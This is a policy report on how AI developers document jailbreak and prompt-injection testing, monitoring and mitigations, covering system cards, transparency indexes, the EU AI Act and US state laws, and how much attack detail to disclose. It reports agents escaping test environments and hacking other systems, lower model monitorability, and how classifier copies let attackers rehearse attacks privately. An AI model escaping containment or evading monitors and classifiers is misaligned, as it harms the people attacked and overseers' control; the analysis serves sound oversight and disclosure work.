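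Developers differed most in what they published about dangerous capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what seven developers had reported by July 2025, including xAI (now SpaceXAI) and two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. For biology and chemistry, it lists more than ten evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, described over 16 pages of the system card and compared with the performance of people and other AI models. It rates the detail for Gemini 2.5 Pro as "moderate", and its entry for DeepSeek's R1 is "None".

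Missing tests are a bigger problem for R1 than for a hosted model, because DeepSeek can't withdraw the downloaded weights if a later test finds something alarming.

A rival's card sometimes supplies some of the missing information. Anthropic's September card includes Gray Swan's prompt injection results for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and 1.0% of the time against Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The success rate against most of the models from other companies was between 24% and 53%.

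These comparisons have weaknesses. Gray Swan didn't test Qwen 3.8 in a graphical interface, where most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred, so Qwen's overall score may overstate its resistance to attacks. A company also has an obvious incentive to publish comparisons that favor its own models. Still, a firm considering Qwen is better off with results from a competitor's card than with none.

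### OpenAI's Deployment Safety Hub

OpenAI publishes its system cards as web pages on its Deployment Safety Hub, where it can revise and expand them. For example, it posted the first version of the GPT-5.6 card on 26 June 2026, when it had released the three GPT-5.6 models only as a preview and was still testing them with partners. A later card, dated 9 July, has a change log, and its opening list of the most important things to know has six items instead of five. In both versions, OpenAI treated all three models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk.

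Publishing a card for a preview lets outsiders object before the wider launch. It also means that two people who cite "the GPT-5.6 card" may have read different documents.

OpenAI also revised the GPT-6 Astra card. The change log for September 2026 lists corrected values and a new appendix. Without the log, a reader who had copied the old values into a comparison could not tell which ones OpenAI had replaced. Anyone citing a card from the hub should give the version date and preferably save a copy.

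In the opening list of the Astra card, OpenAI says it now monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, which takes significant computing power. In the next item, it reports that Astra's monitorability, roughly how easily an observer can spot such behaviour, is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitoring matters more, and probably works less well, if a model is harder to monitor.

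In a shorter page for readers who won't open the full card, OpenAI says that Astra responds more safely than Sol to difficult requests drawn from real use and human red teaming, and that it refuses fewer harmless ones. A company choosing a model can start with this page, but needs the card for the figures.

### When the test changes

OpenAI's connector results are hard to track across models. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave a single robustness score for attacks through connectors. In the GPT-5.6 card, it reported a perfect score for Sol on the known connector attacks and added results for GPT-Red's new ones. By the time of Astra, OpenAI had dropped the connector test because it considered the test too easy.

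OpenAI reasonably dropped a test that had become too easy for its recent models, but this leaves no measure that covers both GPT-5.5 and Astra. The GPT-Red results can't continue the series because they come from an adaptive attacker rather than a fixed list. OpenAI could have made the two models comparable by running the new attacks on GPT-5.5 as well.

Anthropic does rerun tests on older models, and the results show how much a change of test can matter. These are its figures for the same model, Claude Opus 5, on a coding test with 40 tasks and 200 attempts at each, with thinking on and no probes:

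| Card and test | Successful attempts | Tasks broken at least once |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| September 2026, with fallbacks included | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| September 2026, with fallbacks and a stronger attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |

The rise from 0.56% to 2.68% probably comes from the fallbacks, since Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5. The rise to 90.93% comes from the attacker, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. With probes on, the stronger attacker still succeeded 18.21% of the time and broke all 40 tasks.

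Anthropic considers the stronger attacker unrealistically powerful but plans to make it the main coding benchmark. Future cards will therefore probably show much higher rates than the July card did, even if the models are no weaker.

Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks grew from 28 scenarios to 37, and the success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. Anthropic now leaves out of its chart any model that was a target in the competitions where people wrote the attacks, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than other models. This makes the comparison among the remaining models fairer, but some older models are no longer on the chart, so readers can't use it to measure progress since those models.

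Some of the old results were wrong. Gray Swan discovered that runs labelled "without thinking" for Claude 5 models had used thinking, because the API's default had changed. With the correct setting, 3.57% of attacks in the graphical interface succeeded against Opus 5 without thinking, compared with 0.18% with thinking. A customer who had turned thinking off to save money would have learned from the corrected figures that this made the agent easier to attack. Saved copies of the July card lack the correction, which appears in the September card.

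### Bad results under good headlines

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, examined how Anthropic presented its June 2026 models. It found that Mythos 5 and its mitigations blocked prompt injection less effectively than before, and that the model handled self-harm risks less well. Anthropic had reported both regressions, but without emphasis, under a reassuring headline. Simula's researchers found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and regard the pattern as common to the leading developers.

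The wording of the June summary partly supports them. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview under attack, with coding and computer-use scores "in between those two models", and then highlighted its best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. The phrase "in between" makes it easy to miss that Mythos 5 scored worse than one of its predecessors.

In September, Anthropic was more direct about ordinary harmful requests. The summary of the Fable 5.1 card says that results were mixed and that the model gave undesirable responses somewhat more often than recent Claude models. On prompt injection, however, the summary again highlights only Gray Swan's benchmark, where Fable 5.1 set another record. Without probes, the stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts and broke 38 of the 40 coding tasks (page 86). That attacker was unusually powerful, and there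 are good reasons not to put these results first, but the summary gives no indication that they exist.

To check its own selection of what to report, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the card's alignment section, access to many of the company's internal Slack channels, and instructions to look for misrepresentations and important omissions. Anthropic printed the resulting review in the card. The review described the draft as accurate and "unusually candid", but also listed omissions, including some known blind spots in the company's behavioural tests.

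The list of omissions probably deserves more weight than the praise, since the reviewer was the developer's own model. The review also didn't cover the chapters on jailbreaks and prompt injection, where a similar check could have flagged that the summary mentions only one of the two benchmarks.

### What the transparency indexes measure

Several groups score developers on how much they disclose. Their results differ enormously because they count different things.

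*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from training data and computing power to how people use the model after release. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The fall in the average may partly reflect changes to the index, since the 2025 edition had new indicators and included companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time.

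For *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), researchers read the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different labels. The researchers then created a scoring scheme of 8 sections and 23 subsections, with 45% of the weight on safety evaluation and critical risks, and used AI models to find and score the public documentation of 50 models. This cost less than $3 in total. Developers lost the most points for saying too little about deception, hallucinations and child safety.

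In 2025, the Atlas scored xAI at about 80%, among the best, while the Index ranked it joint last. Both can be right, because a company may publish a card that covers most of the safety headings and still disclose almost nothing about its training data or how people use its models. Someone worried about jailbreaks would learn more from the Atlas, but a completeness score mostly reflects whether a topic appears in the documentation, not whether the tests were any good.

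The Future of Life Institute's comparison of dangerous capability tests goes further by recording how many evaluations each developer reported, in what detail, and whether the results had a human baseline, but it still measures reporting. On any of these scales, a developer should get as much credit for disclosing that an attacker broke all 40 coding tasks as for disclosing that an attacker broke none.

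Developers can also fill long cards with numbers without saying which results would be bad. In Anthropic's latest tests of how much its models help with biology, graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2. The equivalent estimate for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached the next risk threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that outsiders can't tell how high the estimate would have had to be to change the decision.

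Thorough internal testing can also miss things. Anthropic acknowledges in its September card that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught the recent incidents in which its models got out of their test environments. This admission makes the card more informative, and the card deserves a higher disclosure score for it. The admission is also a reason to trust the rest of Anthropic's test results somewhat less.

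### Why developers publish less

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. Fortune (2025) reported that a Google spokesperson called the documentation "forthcoming" on 2 April 2025, and that it still hadn't appeared a week later. The spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release, but customers were already using it without the documentation.

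An expert on AI governance criticised the card as meagre when it came out. Google told Fortune that it would publish a more complete safety report "once per model family". OpenAI published no safety report on GPT-4.1, explaining that it was "not a frontier model".

Both arguments have some merit, since testing is expensive and a minor update seldom creates a new danger on the scale of a biological weapon. But they apply poorly to jailbreaks and prompt injection, where small updates can matter. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the share of attempts that succeeded in the browser test without mitigations fell from 6.04% to 2.64%, while harmful responses through the bare API rose from about 31 to 53 per 1,000 harmful requests. One report for the whole family would have missed both changes. Versions that a developer has trained further for a special purpose, such as coding, may differ even more.

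Customers also cannot infer a cheaper model's robustness from the flagship's results. Browser attacks had a success rate of 0.28% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.09% against Opus 5. With thinking on, the stronger coding attacker's success rates were 19.47% and 90.93%, respectively.

In its instructions to Mythos 5 for the review of its card, Anthropic gave three reasons for withholding details. It didn't want to reveal competitively sensitive information, draw attention to ways of misusing its models, or publish claims it couldn't yet support. The last reason is easy to defend if the developer says that a result is pending. Commercial secrecy is a weaker excuse for leaving out an attack success rate, because a competitor could learn very little from it about how to build a model. A competitor would learn even less from Cowork's missing figure for probes alone, since Anthropic already publishes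 the results on either side of it.

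## What does the law require developers to document?

No law required Google to publish a model card when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. The EU's documentation duties began in August of that year and California's in January 2026, and those in New York and Illinois follow in January 2027. These laws still offer little help to a company that wants to know how well an email assistant resists planted instructions, because lawmakers were mostly concerned with much larger disasters.

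### The AI Act's two sets of duties

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act applies to nearly all general-purpose AI models, which are models that can perform many different tasks. The developer must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and must give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI lists the minimum contents of this documentation. The developer must also tell companies that build the model into their own products what it can and can't do, and Annex XII lists the minimum information they must receive.

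The Code of Practice turns these lists into a standard form. According to the Future of Life Institute, the form covers the model's licence, version, size and architecture, its intended uses, the software and hardware it works with, how the developer trained it and on what data, and how much computing power and energy it uses. It has no heading for attacks or mitigations, and no field for an attack success rate. A company that asks a signatory for the documentation should normally get it within 14 days. The company could reasonably argue that Article 53 also covers a known weakness to planted instructions, because that is a limitation it needs to understand.

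Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk, meaning risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely through the EU's market or society. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate these models, which includes doing and documenting adversarial testing, the Act's term for red teaming. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from attackers.

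The Act says that evaluations should reflect the state of the art, but it doesn't specify how many attempts an attacker should get, whether the attacker should adapt to the defences, or which products to test. Developers have to consult the Code for more detail.

### Why sign a voluntary code?

The Code gives signatories a list of measures to follow, and until the EU has formal technical standards, the Act allows them to rely on the Code to show that they comply. Other developers must find their own way to show compliance. The Commission also considers a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

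However, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the official text of the chapter on the most advanced models, that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Much of the text also relies on words such as "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art", so two signatories could do very different amounts of work and both believe they had kept their promises.

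### The Model Report, item by item

A Model Report begins by describing how the developer built the model, how people are likely to use it, and how its versions differ in their risks and mitigations. Comparing versions would help with models such as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights but different mitigations. The developer also supplies the system prompt and explains which principles the model should follow, which of them take priority, and which topics it should refuse to help with.

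Next come the reasons for going ahead. The developer has to justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The justification must include a safety margin. In the Code, this means an allowance for uncertainty, for instance because the tests may have missed some of the model's abilities or because someone may get around a mitigation or switch it off. (Anthropic uses the same term for blocking harmless requests as a precaution.)

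The developer must then compare the risks with mitigations in place and with the model "fully elicited". Eliciting a model means trying to bring out everything it can do, for example by giving it better tools, more computing time or extra training. The testers should be at least as good at this as the people who might misuse the model. The comparison resembles FAR.AI's proposal to report results with and without mitigations, but Samwald and colleagues allow risk estimates in words. A signatory could rate the risk "high" without mitigations and "moderate" with them.

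The Model Report must also include all evaluation results that help the AI Office understand the systemic risks, which makes a vague risk estimate easier to challenge. For each evaluation, the developer explains the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, and how the results compare across model versions and settings and, where possible, with those of human participants.

Developers must provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs for each relevant evaluation. If half of the transcripts have a problem, the chance that at least one of five samples shows it is 97%. If one in ten has the problem, the chance is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). An error that affected every run, such as the mistaken use of thinking in the Gray Swan tests, would probably be visible if the samples included the model's reasoning. To find rarer errors, the AI Office would have to use its right to ask for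 a larger sample.

The developer must describe every safety mitigation, how it meets the Code's requirements, and its limitations. The Code requires, among other things, that mitigations withstand "adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and harmful retraining. The more the case for releasing a model depends on a mitigation, the more thoroughly the developer must test it. The developer should test whether the mitigation works as planned, whether anyone has circumvented or deactivated it, and how likely it is to become less effective. Testing for deactivation might have caught Anthropic's lapse with its contractors' chats. No item requires the developer to document a mitigation's false-positive rate.

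Developers separately describe how they protect the model's weights, including which thieves they intend to stop. The Code defines one kind of thief in detail, as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. Signatories can choose their own definition of a jailbreaker, though a similarly detailed definition in the Code would make results from different developers much easier to compare.

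The remaining items concern outsiders and the future:

- reports by the external evaluators and security reviewers, or an explanation of why no external evaluator took part
- the developer's plans for the model over the next six months
- anything that changes the wider risk landscape, such as a model whose reasoning has become harder for people to read

The last item would cover news like OpenAI's finding that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

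The AI Office should have the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send an interim version first and the full one up to 15 business days later. Smaller companies may give less detail.

### What forces an update

Signatories must update a Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously weakened their case for accepting the risks. Samwald and colleagues give five examples:

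- One of the conditions that the developer listed has come true.
- The model's abilities or behaviour have changed, perhaps because it has new tools.
- People are using it differently, or in different products.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New evidence or better test methods suggest that the original assessment was wrong.

The fourth example means a developer can't ignore an incident just because it happened to a competitor's model. The fifth could apply when an evaluator builds a stronger attacker. Gray Swan's improved coding attacker might count if its attacks affected one of the model's systemic risks.

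A developer who changes a model on purpose must finish updating its documentation before releasing the change. In other cases, the developer has a "reasonable" time to finish the update, then five business days to send it, counted only from when the developer approves it internally. For its most capable models, a developer must normally update the documentation every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. Every update needs a version number, a date, and an explanation of what changed and why.

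A model is exempt from the six-month updates and the need for external evaluators if it is at least as safe as an earlier one that the developer has already assessed. It must score no higher than the earlier model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not pose any materially different danger. The exemption resembles Google's argument for one full report per model family but is stricter, because the developer has to justify treating the new model as equivalent.

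Serious incidents require a separate report. A signatory has two days to report after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. A complete report includes the inputs that led to the incident and any mitigations that failed or were bypassed.

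### Enforcement in the EU

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). Developers have until August 2027 to document models they released before August 2025.

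The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* is by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. In Mätzler's experience, the Office took a very cooperative approach before August, but it now expects companies to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the Code or complied in another way. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream companies. The channel for downstream companies could matter a lot to a small firm that can't get an answer from its supplier.

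The Commission may soon open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters (December 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of 4 December that it planned to do so as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked them how they test and contain their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026).

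Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, a developer might not have to document some of its most alarming results until it decides to sell the model. The argument is probably weaker for signatories of the Code, who have accepted that risk management also covers development before a model reaches the market.

### California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, the detailed rules come from the states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of the most advanced AI, but that state laws and bills are converging on requiring developers to publish their safety frameworks. A framework describes how a company will assess and reduce catastrophic risk from its models in general.

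California acted first, with SB 53. New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to align it with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the first of the three laws to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

All three laws apply to "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Later training of an existing model counts towards the total. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". In these states, such a classification now depends on the number of calculations used in training.

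California requires every developer of a frontier model to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, lists the few things the report must contain: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

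Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps they took under their framework. They can put them in a system card. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable. The table below draws mainly on a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

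| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
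| Independent audit of large developers | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

California can impose these penalties only on large developers, and a million-dollar fine is less than 0.2% of any such company's annual revenue. Smaller developers must publish the basic report, but they face none of these penalties if they don't.

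SB 53 is deliberately modest. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls its approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required annual audits and incident reports within 72 hours. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 53 also dropped a requirement to disclose testing. Illinois has since required audits. Its auditors check whether a developer has complied with the law, including by following its own framework, so a developer with weak mitigations could pass if it had done everything it promised.

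The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, whereas under the EU's Code it can require a report within five days. If an agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers, that doesn't count unless the agent hurts someone, causes a catastrophe, or deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A universal jailbreak, even one that gets a model to help with biological weapons, isn't an incident until someone uses it to cause catastrophic harm.

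### When a false statement breaks the law

SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed have the same rule. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. These rules also apply outside official documents, so a statement in a blog post or an interview could break them.

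Suppose a developer writes in a system card that testers found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons, although one tester had reported such a jailbreak a week earlier. If the company knew about the report, it has probably broken the law. If the report was unread, the company could use the exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A court would then have to decide whether it was reasonable to publish without checking for unread reports. Courts may also have to decide whether a reassuring summary can be misleading when the tables below it are accurate.

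A large developer also commits a separate violation if it fails to follow its own framework, even if it has said nothing false. If a company commits in its framework to running classifiers on every conversation, but they are off for some users, it may be liable even if it believed the commitment when it made it. Readers therefore have more reason than before to trust firm commitments, but companies also have a reason to write vaguer ones.

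The European Commission can fine developers for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its formal requests for information.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no special law on AI documentation, but it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reported that the agency had confirmed subpoenas to both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, mitigations and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). A subpoena is only a demand for evidence, so the investigation doesn't show that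 anything in either company's documentation is false.

The FTC may be able to act against claims that the state laws miss. A company that advertised a browser agent as safe from planted instructions, knowing that attacks often succeeded, might be deceiving its customers even if it said nothing about a catastrophe. Companies may respond by publishing less, since a developer that never publishes an attack success rate can't be accused of misstating it. Requiring developers to publish the rate would remove that advantage, but none of these laws requires it for ordinary products.

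### Which attacks the laws leave out

The table below shows what each duty requires developers to record about attacks, mitigations and performance.

| Duty | Attacks | Mitigations | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code's form for Article 53 | No field | No field | No field for results under attack |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Adversarial testing for systemic risks | Measures against systemic risks | Evaluation results |
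| Model Report | Jailbreaks and retraining, where they affect systemic risks | All safety mitigations, with their limitations | All relevant evaluation results, with methods and samples |
| State transparency report | Nothing specific | Other steps taken under the framework, in summary | Results of catastrophic risk assessments, in summary |
| EU incident report | Chain of events and the inputs used | Mitigations that failed or that someone got around | Related patterns, including data on near misses |
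| State incident report | A short, plain statement of what happened | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

The Model Report comes closest to the attack and mitigation entries that a company or researcher would want, but it covers only systemic risks. Every signatory to the Code must assess four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for others, such as risks to privacy or mental health.

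In the three states, a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Most attacks on deployed products fall far short of that:

| Attack | EU Code | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak gets expert help with a biological weapon | Covered | Covered |
| A jailbreak helps a criminal to carry out a major cyberattack | Covered | Doubtful if the criminal supervises the model |
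| A planted email makes an assistant forward private messages | Probably not in the Model Report; possibly a reportable incident | Not covered |
| A planted web page takes over thousands of browser agents | Covered if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk | Only if the damage could be catastrophic |
| A chatbot user gets around refusals about self-harm | Signatories must consider risks to public mental health; a death is reportable | Not covered |

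The state laws count a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk (second row) only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A hacker who directs the model step by step arguably provides that supervision, so even an attack that did billions of dollars of damage might fall outside the definition. Many of the requests that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are meant to block come from people who want help with attacks they direct themselves.

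The third row is the invented email assistant again. Other laws, such as data protection laws, may apply once someone has stolen the messages, but none of the duties above clearly requires the developer to publish how often such theft succeeded in tests. Under the three state laws, Anthropic could have left out most of the nine pages on prompt injection in its September card.

Lawmakers have good reasons to begin with catastrophes. Nobody can undo an epidemic, whereas a company that has a bad experience with an email assistant can change suppliers. Detailed testing rules could also be out of date within months, as OpenAI's connector test was. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

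Lawmakers could require developers to publish the attack success rate for each product they sell, with the number of attempts and the date, but let them choose which attacks to test. Illinois already requires machine-readable summaries, which would make such figures easier to compare. In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act may consider additional publication requirements without a new law. Those requirements must serve the Act's purpose, so the office could probably require developers to report how well a model resists jailbreaks for biological weapons, but would find it harder to justify the same requirement for email theft.

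## How much detail can be published without helping attackers?

Even if a law required developers to publish an attack success rate for every product, they would still have to decide how much else to reveal. For example, the invented email assistant's documentation lists "calendar invitations not tested" among the known limits of a mitigation. Customers can respond by switching off calendar access, but attackers can also use the entry to choose what to try first.

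### The case for publishing

A company can't turn off a risky setting in response to an attack it has never heard of, but attackers often already know about the attack. Tests have already shown that leading models can be broken, so a developer that admits this about its own model tells attackers nothing new. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. According to *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*, NIST has analysed a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack agents built on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once.

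Secrecy also hides weak mitigations. If outsiders can't see that a classifier misses half of all attacks, nobody will press the developer to improve it, and customers will rely on it more than they should. Other developers may have the same weakness without knowing it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed failures such as the lapse with its contractors' chats partly so that other companies would check for similar gaps.

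Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that attackers know how a cipher works, so they keep only the key secret. By that standard, a mitigation that fails as soon as attackers read its description was already weak before publication.

### The case for holding back

Many would-be attackers couldn't find a jailbreak themselves. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 could. If a developer publishes a working prompt, the other 950 can use it too, just by copying and pasting it. Some of these people are very dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and explosives.

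Publishing an attack can't be undone, and it can also harm people who had no say in the decision. Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so a developer that publishes an attack after protecting its own model may expose other companies' customers.

The comparison with ciphers also has a weakness, because a classifier has nothing like a key. An owner can replace a stolen key in minutes, but retraining a classifier takes longer and may open new gaps. An attacker who probes a live classifier risks a ban with every blocked request. With a copy of the classifier, the attacker could test thousands of variations in private and send only the one that works. Detailed rules or training data might be enough to build an approximate copy, much as Microsoft's red team copied the model that allocated cloud resources.

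The cases for publishing and withholding details conflict less than they seem to. Customers mostly need to know that a weakness exists, how serious it is and what they can do about it. The most dangerous details are those that let someone carry out the attack. The difficult decisions are how much to publish about unfixed weaknesses and the design of mitigations.

### Are jailbreaks like software flaws?

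Software security has long compromised by delaying publication. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a coordination centre in the United States, has taken reports of software flaws, helped the affected companies repair them, and published advisories once the repairs were out. Researchers typically kept a flaw private for a few months, so by the time the public learned of it, the information was much less useful to attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI developers to adopt the same practice.

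The comparison works well for flaws in the ordinary software around a model, such as the outdated component in Microsoft's video application. The compromise may work even better for hosted products. Owners of ordinary software often install fixes weeks late, and attackers can use the advisory against them in the meantime. A developer that hosts its own model can update a classifier for every customer at once, so it may not need to keep the flaw secret for as long.

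The comparison is weaker for the model itself, because there may be no complete repair. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Both could be right, since a developer may block the known versions within days and still spend months on new variations from an adaptive attacker. In that case, "publish once it's fixed" is a poor rule, and the developer needs another trigger for publishing, such as a successful retest or a deadline.

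A jailbreak may also work on several models that share no code, and investigators can only find out by trying it on each one. A flaw in a shared software component is easier to trace, because investigators can look up which products contain it.

The software practice of withholding details until a repair is ready suits open-weight models least, because the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded. The developer should probably describe the class of attack early, without ever publishing a working example, so that companies running the model can add their own filters.

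### What an attacker gains from each part of an entry

| Part of the entry | What an attacker gains | What readers lose without it | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack class | Very little, since NIST, MITRE and OWASP publish the classes | They can't tell which settings and data are at risk | Everyone |
| Attack success rate | A hint about which product to try first | They can't compare products or judge a mitigation | Everyone |
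| Mitigation design | Help with planning, and more of it as the detail increases | They don't know what protection to add | Everyone in outline; vetted researchers in full |
| Threshold, detection rules and training data | A way to rehearse the attack in private | Little, if they have the test results | Vetted researchers and regulators |
| Working example | The attack itself | They can't reproduce the result | People who repair the flaw or check the claim |

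A success rate can become more sensitive as the developer breaks it down. Reporting that attacks succeeded in 3 of 200 attempts is harmless, but reporting that one named technique succeeded in 190 of 200 is close to recommending it. The developer may reasonably delay that second figure until it has a mitigation, but it should still publish the overall rate with that technique's results included.

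Knowing a classifier's threshold helps an attacker little if they can't see the scores. An attacker who learns that the classifier blocks everything above 80 still has to guess what will score lower, and each guess may attract attention. The threshold is far more useful to someone who can run the classifier themselves. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has open weights, so a company that relies on it and publishes the exact written policy gives attackers almost everything they need to test their attacks privately first.

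A developer can tell customers which requests are forbidden without revealing how its classifiers detect them. Anthropic's public list for Fable 5 shows that its classifiers should block ransomware and allow debugging, but it doesn't explain how they recognise either. Users need this kind of list to know which work the model will refuse, and it gives criminals little help because they would already expect ransomware to be forbidden.

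Developers can measure how much a mitigation depends on secrecy by giving one team of testers only the public documentation and an equally skilled team the full design, then letting both attack. If the first team succeeds in 2% of attempts and the second in 3%, there is little reason to hide the design. If the second team succeeds in 60%, the design should stay private for now, but the developer should publish both figures, because customers need to know that a single leak could make the mitigation ineffective.

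The public version should say that calendar invitations were not tested. TAIRC would publish unresolved limitations but restrict unpatched attacks, which seems right. A thief would probably try calendar invitations anyway, and customers who know about the gap can take an easy precaution. If testers later found an invitation that did steal mail, the developer should warn customers that calendar invitations are unsafe but withhold the invitation's text.

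Reports of real misuse can follow the same rule. In its September 2026 threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tried to judge how much Claude had added to the speed, scale and depth of the attackers' work. Security teams can learn from this information without seeing the prompts.

### Who should see what

These distinctions suggest different levels of access:

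| Reader | What they should get | Closest existing arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Attack classes, success rates, mitigations in outline, known limits, and a note of what the developer has removed | System cards; summarised Model Reports |
| Business customers | Results for their own settings, advice on configuration, and early warning of open weaknesses | The documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for companies building on a model |
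| Vetted researchers | Full designs and results, with working examples where they need them | METR's access to unredacted Anthropic reports |
| Regulators | Everything they need to check the developer's case | Unredacted Model Reports in the EU; incident reports in US states |

The arrangement for business customers is the least developed, since the EU's standard form has no field for attacks. Details shared with customers also can't be relied on to stay secret. If 1,000 customers receive a document and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 63%. An attacker could also become a customer. Developers should therefore give customers only details that they could tolerate becoming public, and send a working example of an attack only to customers who must fix something.

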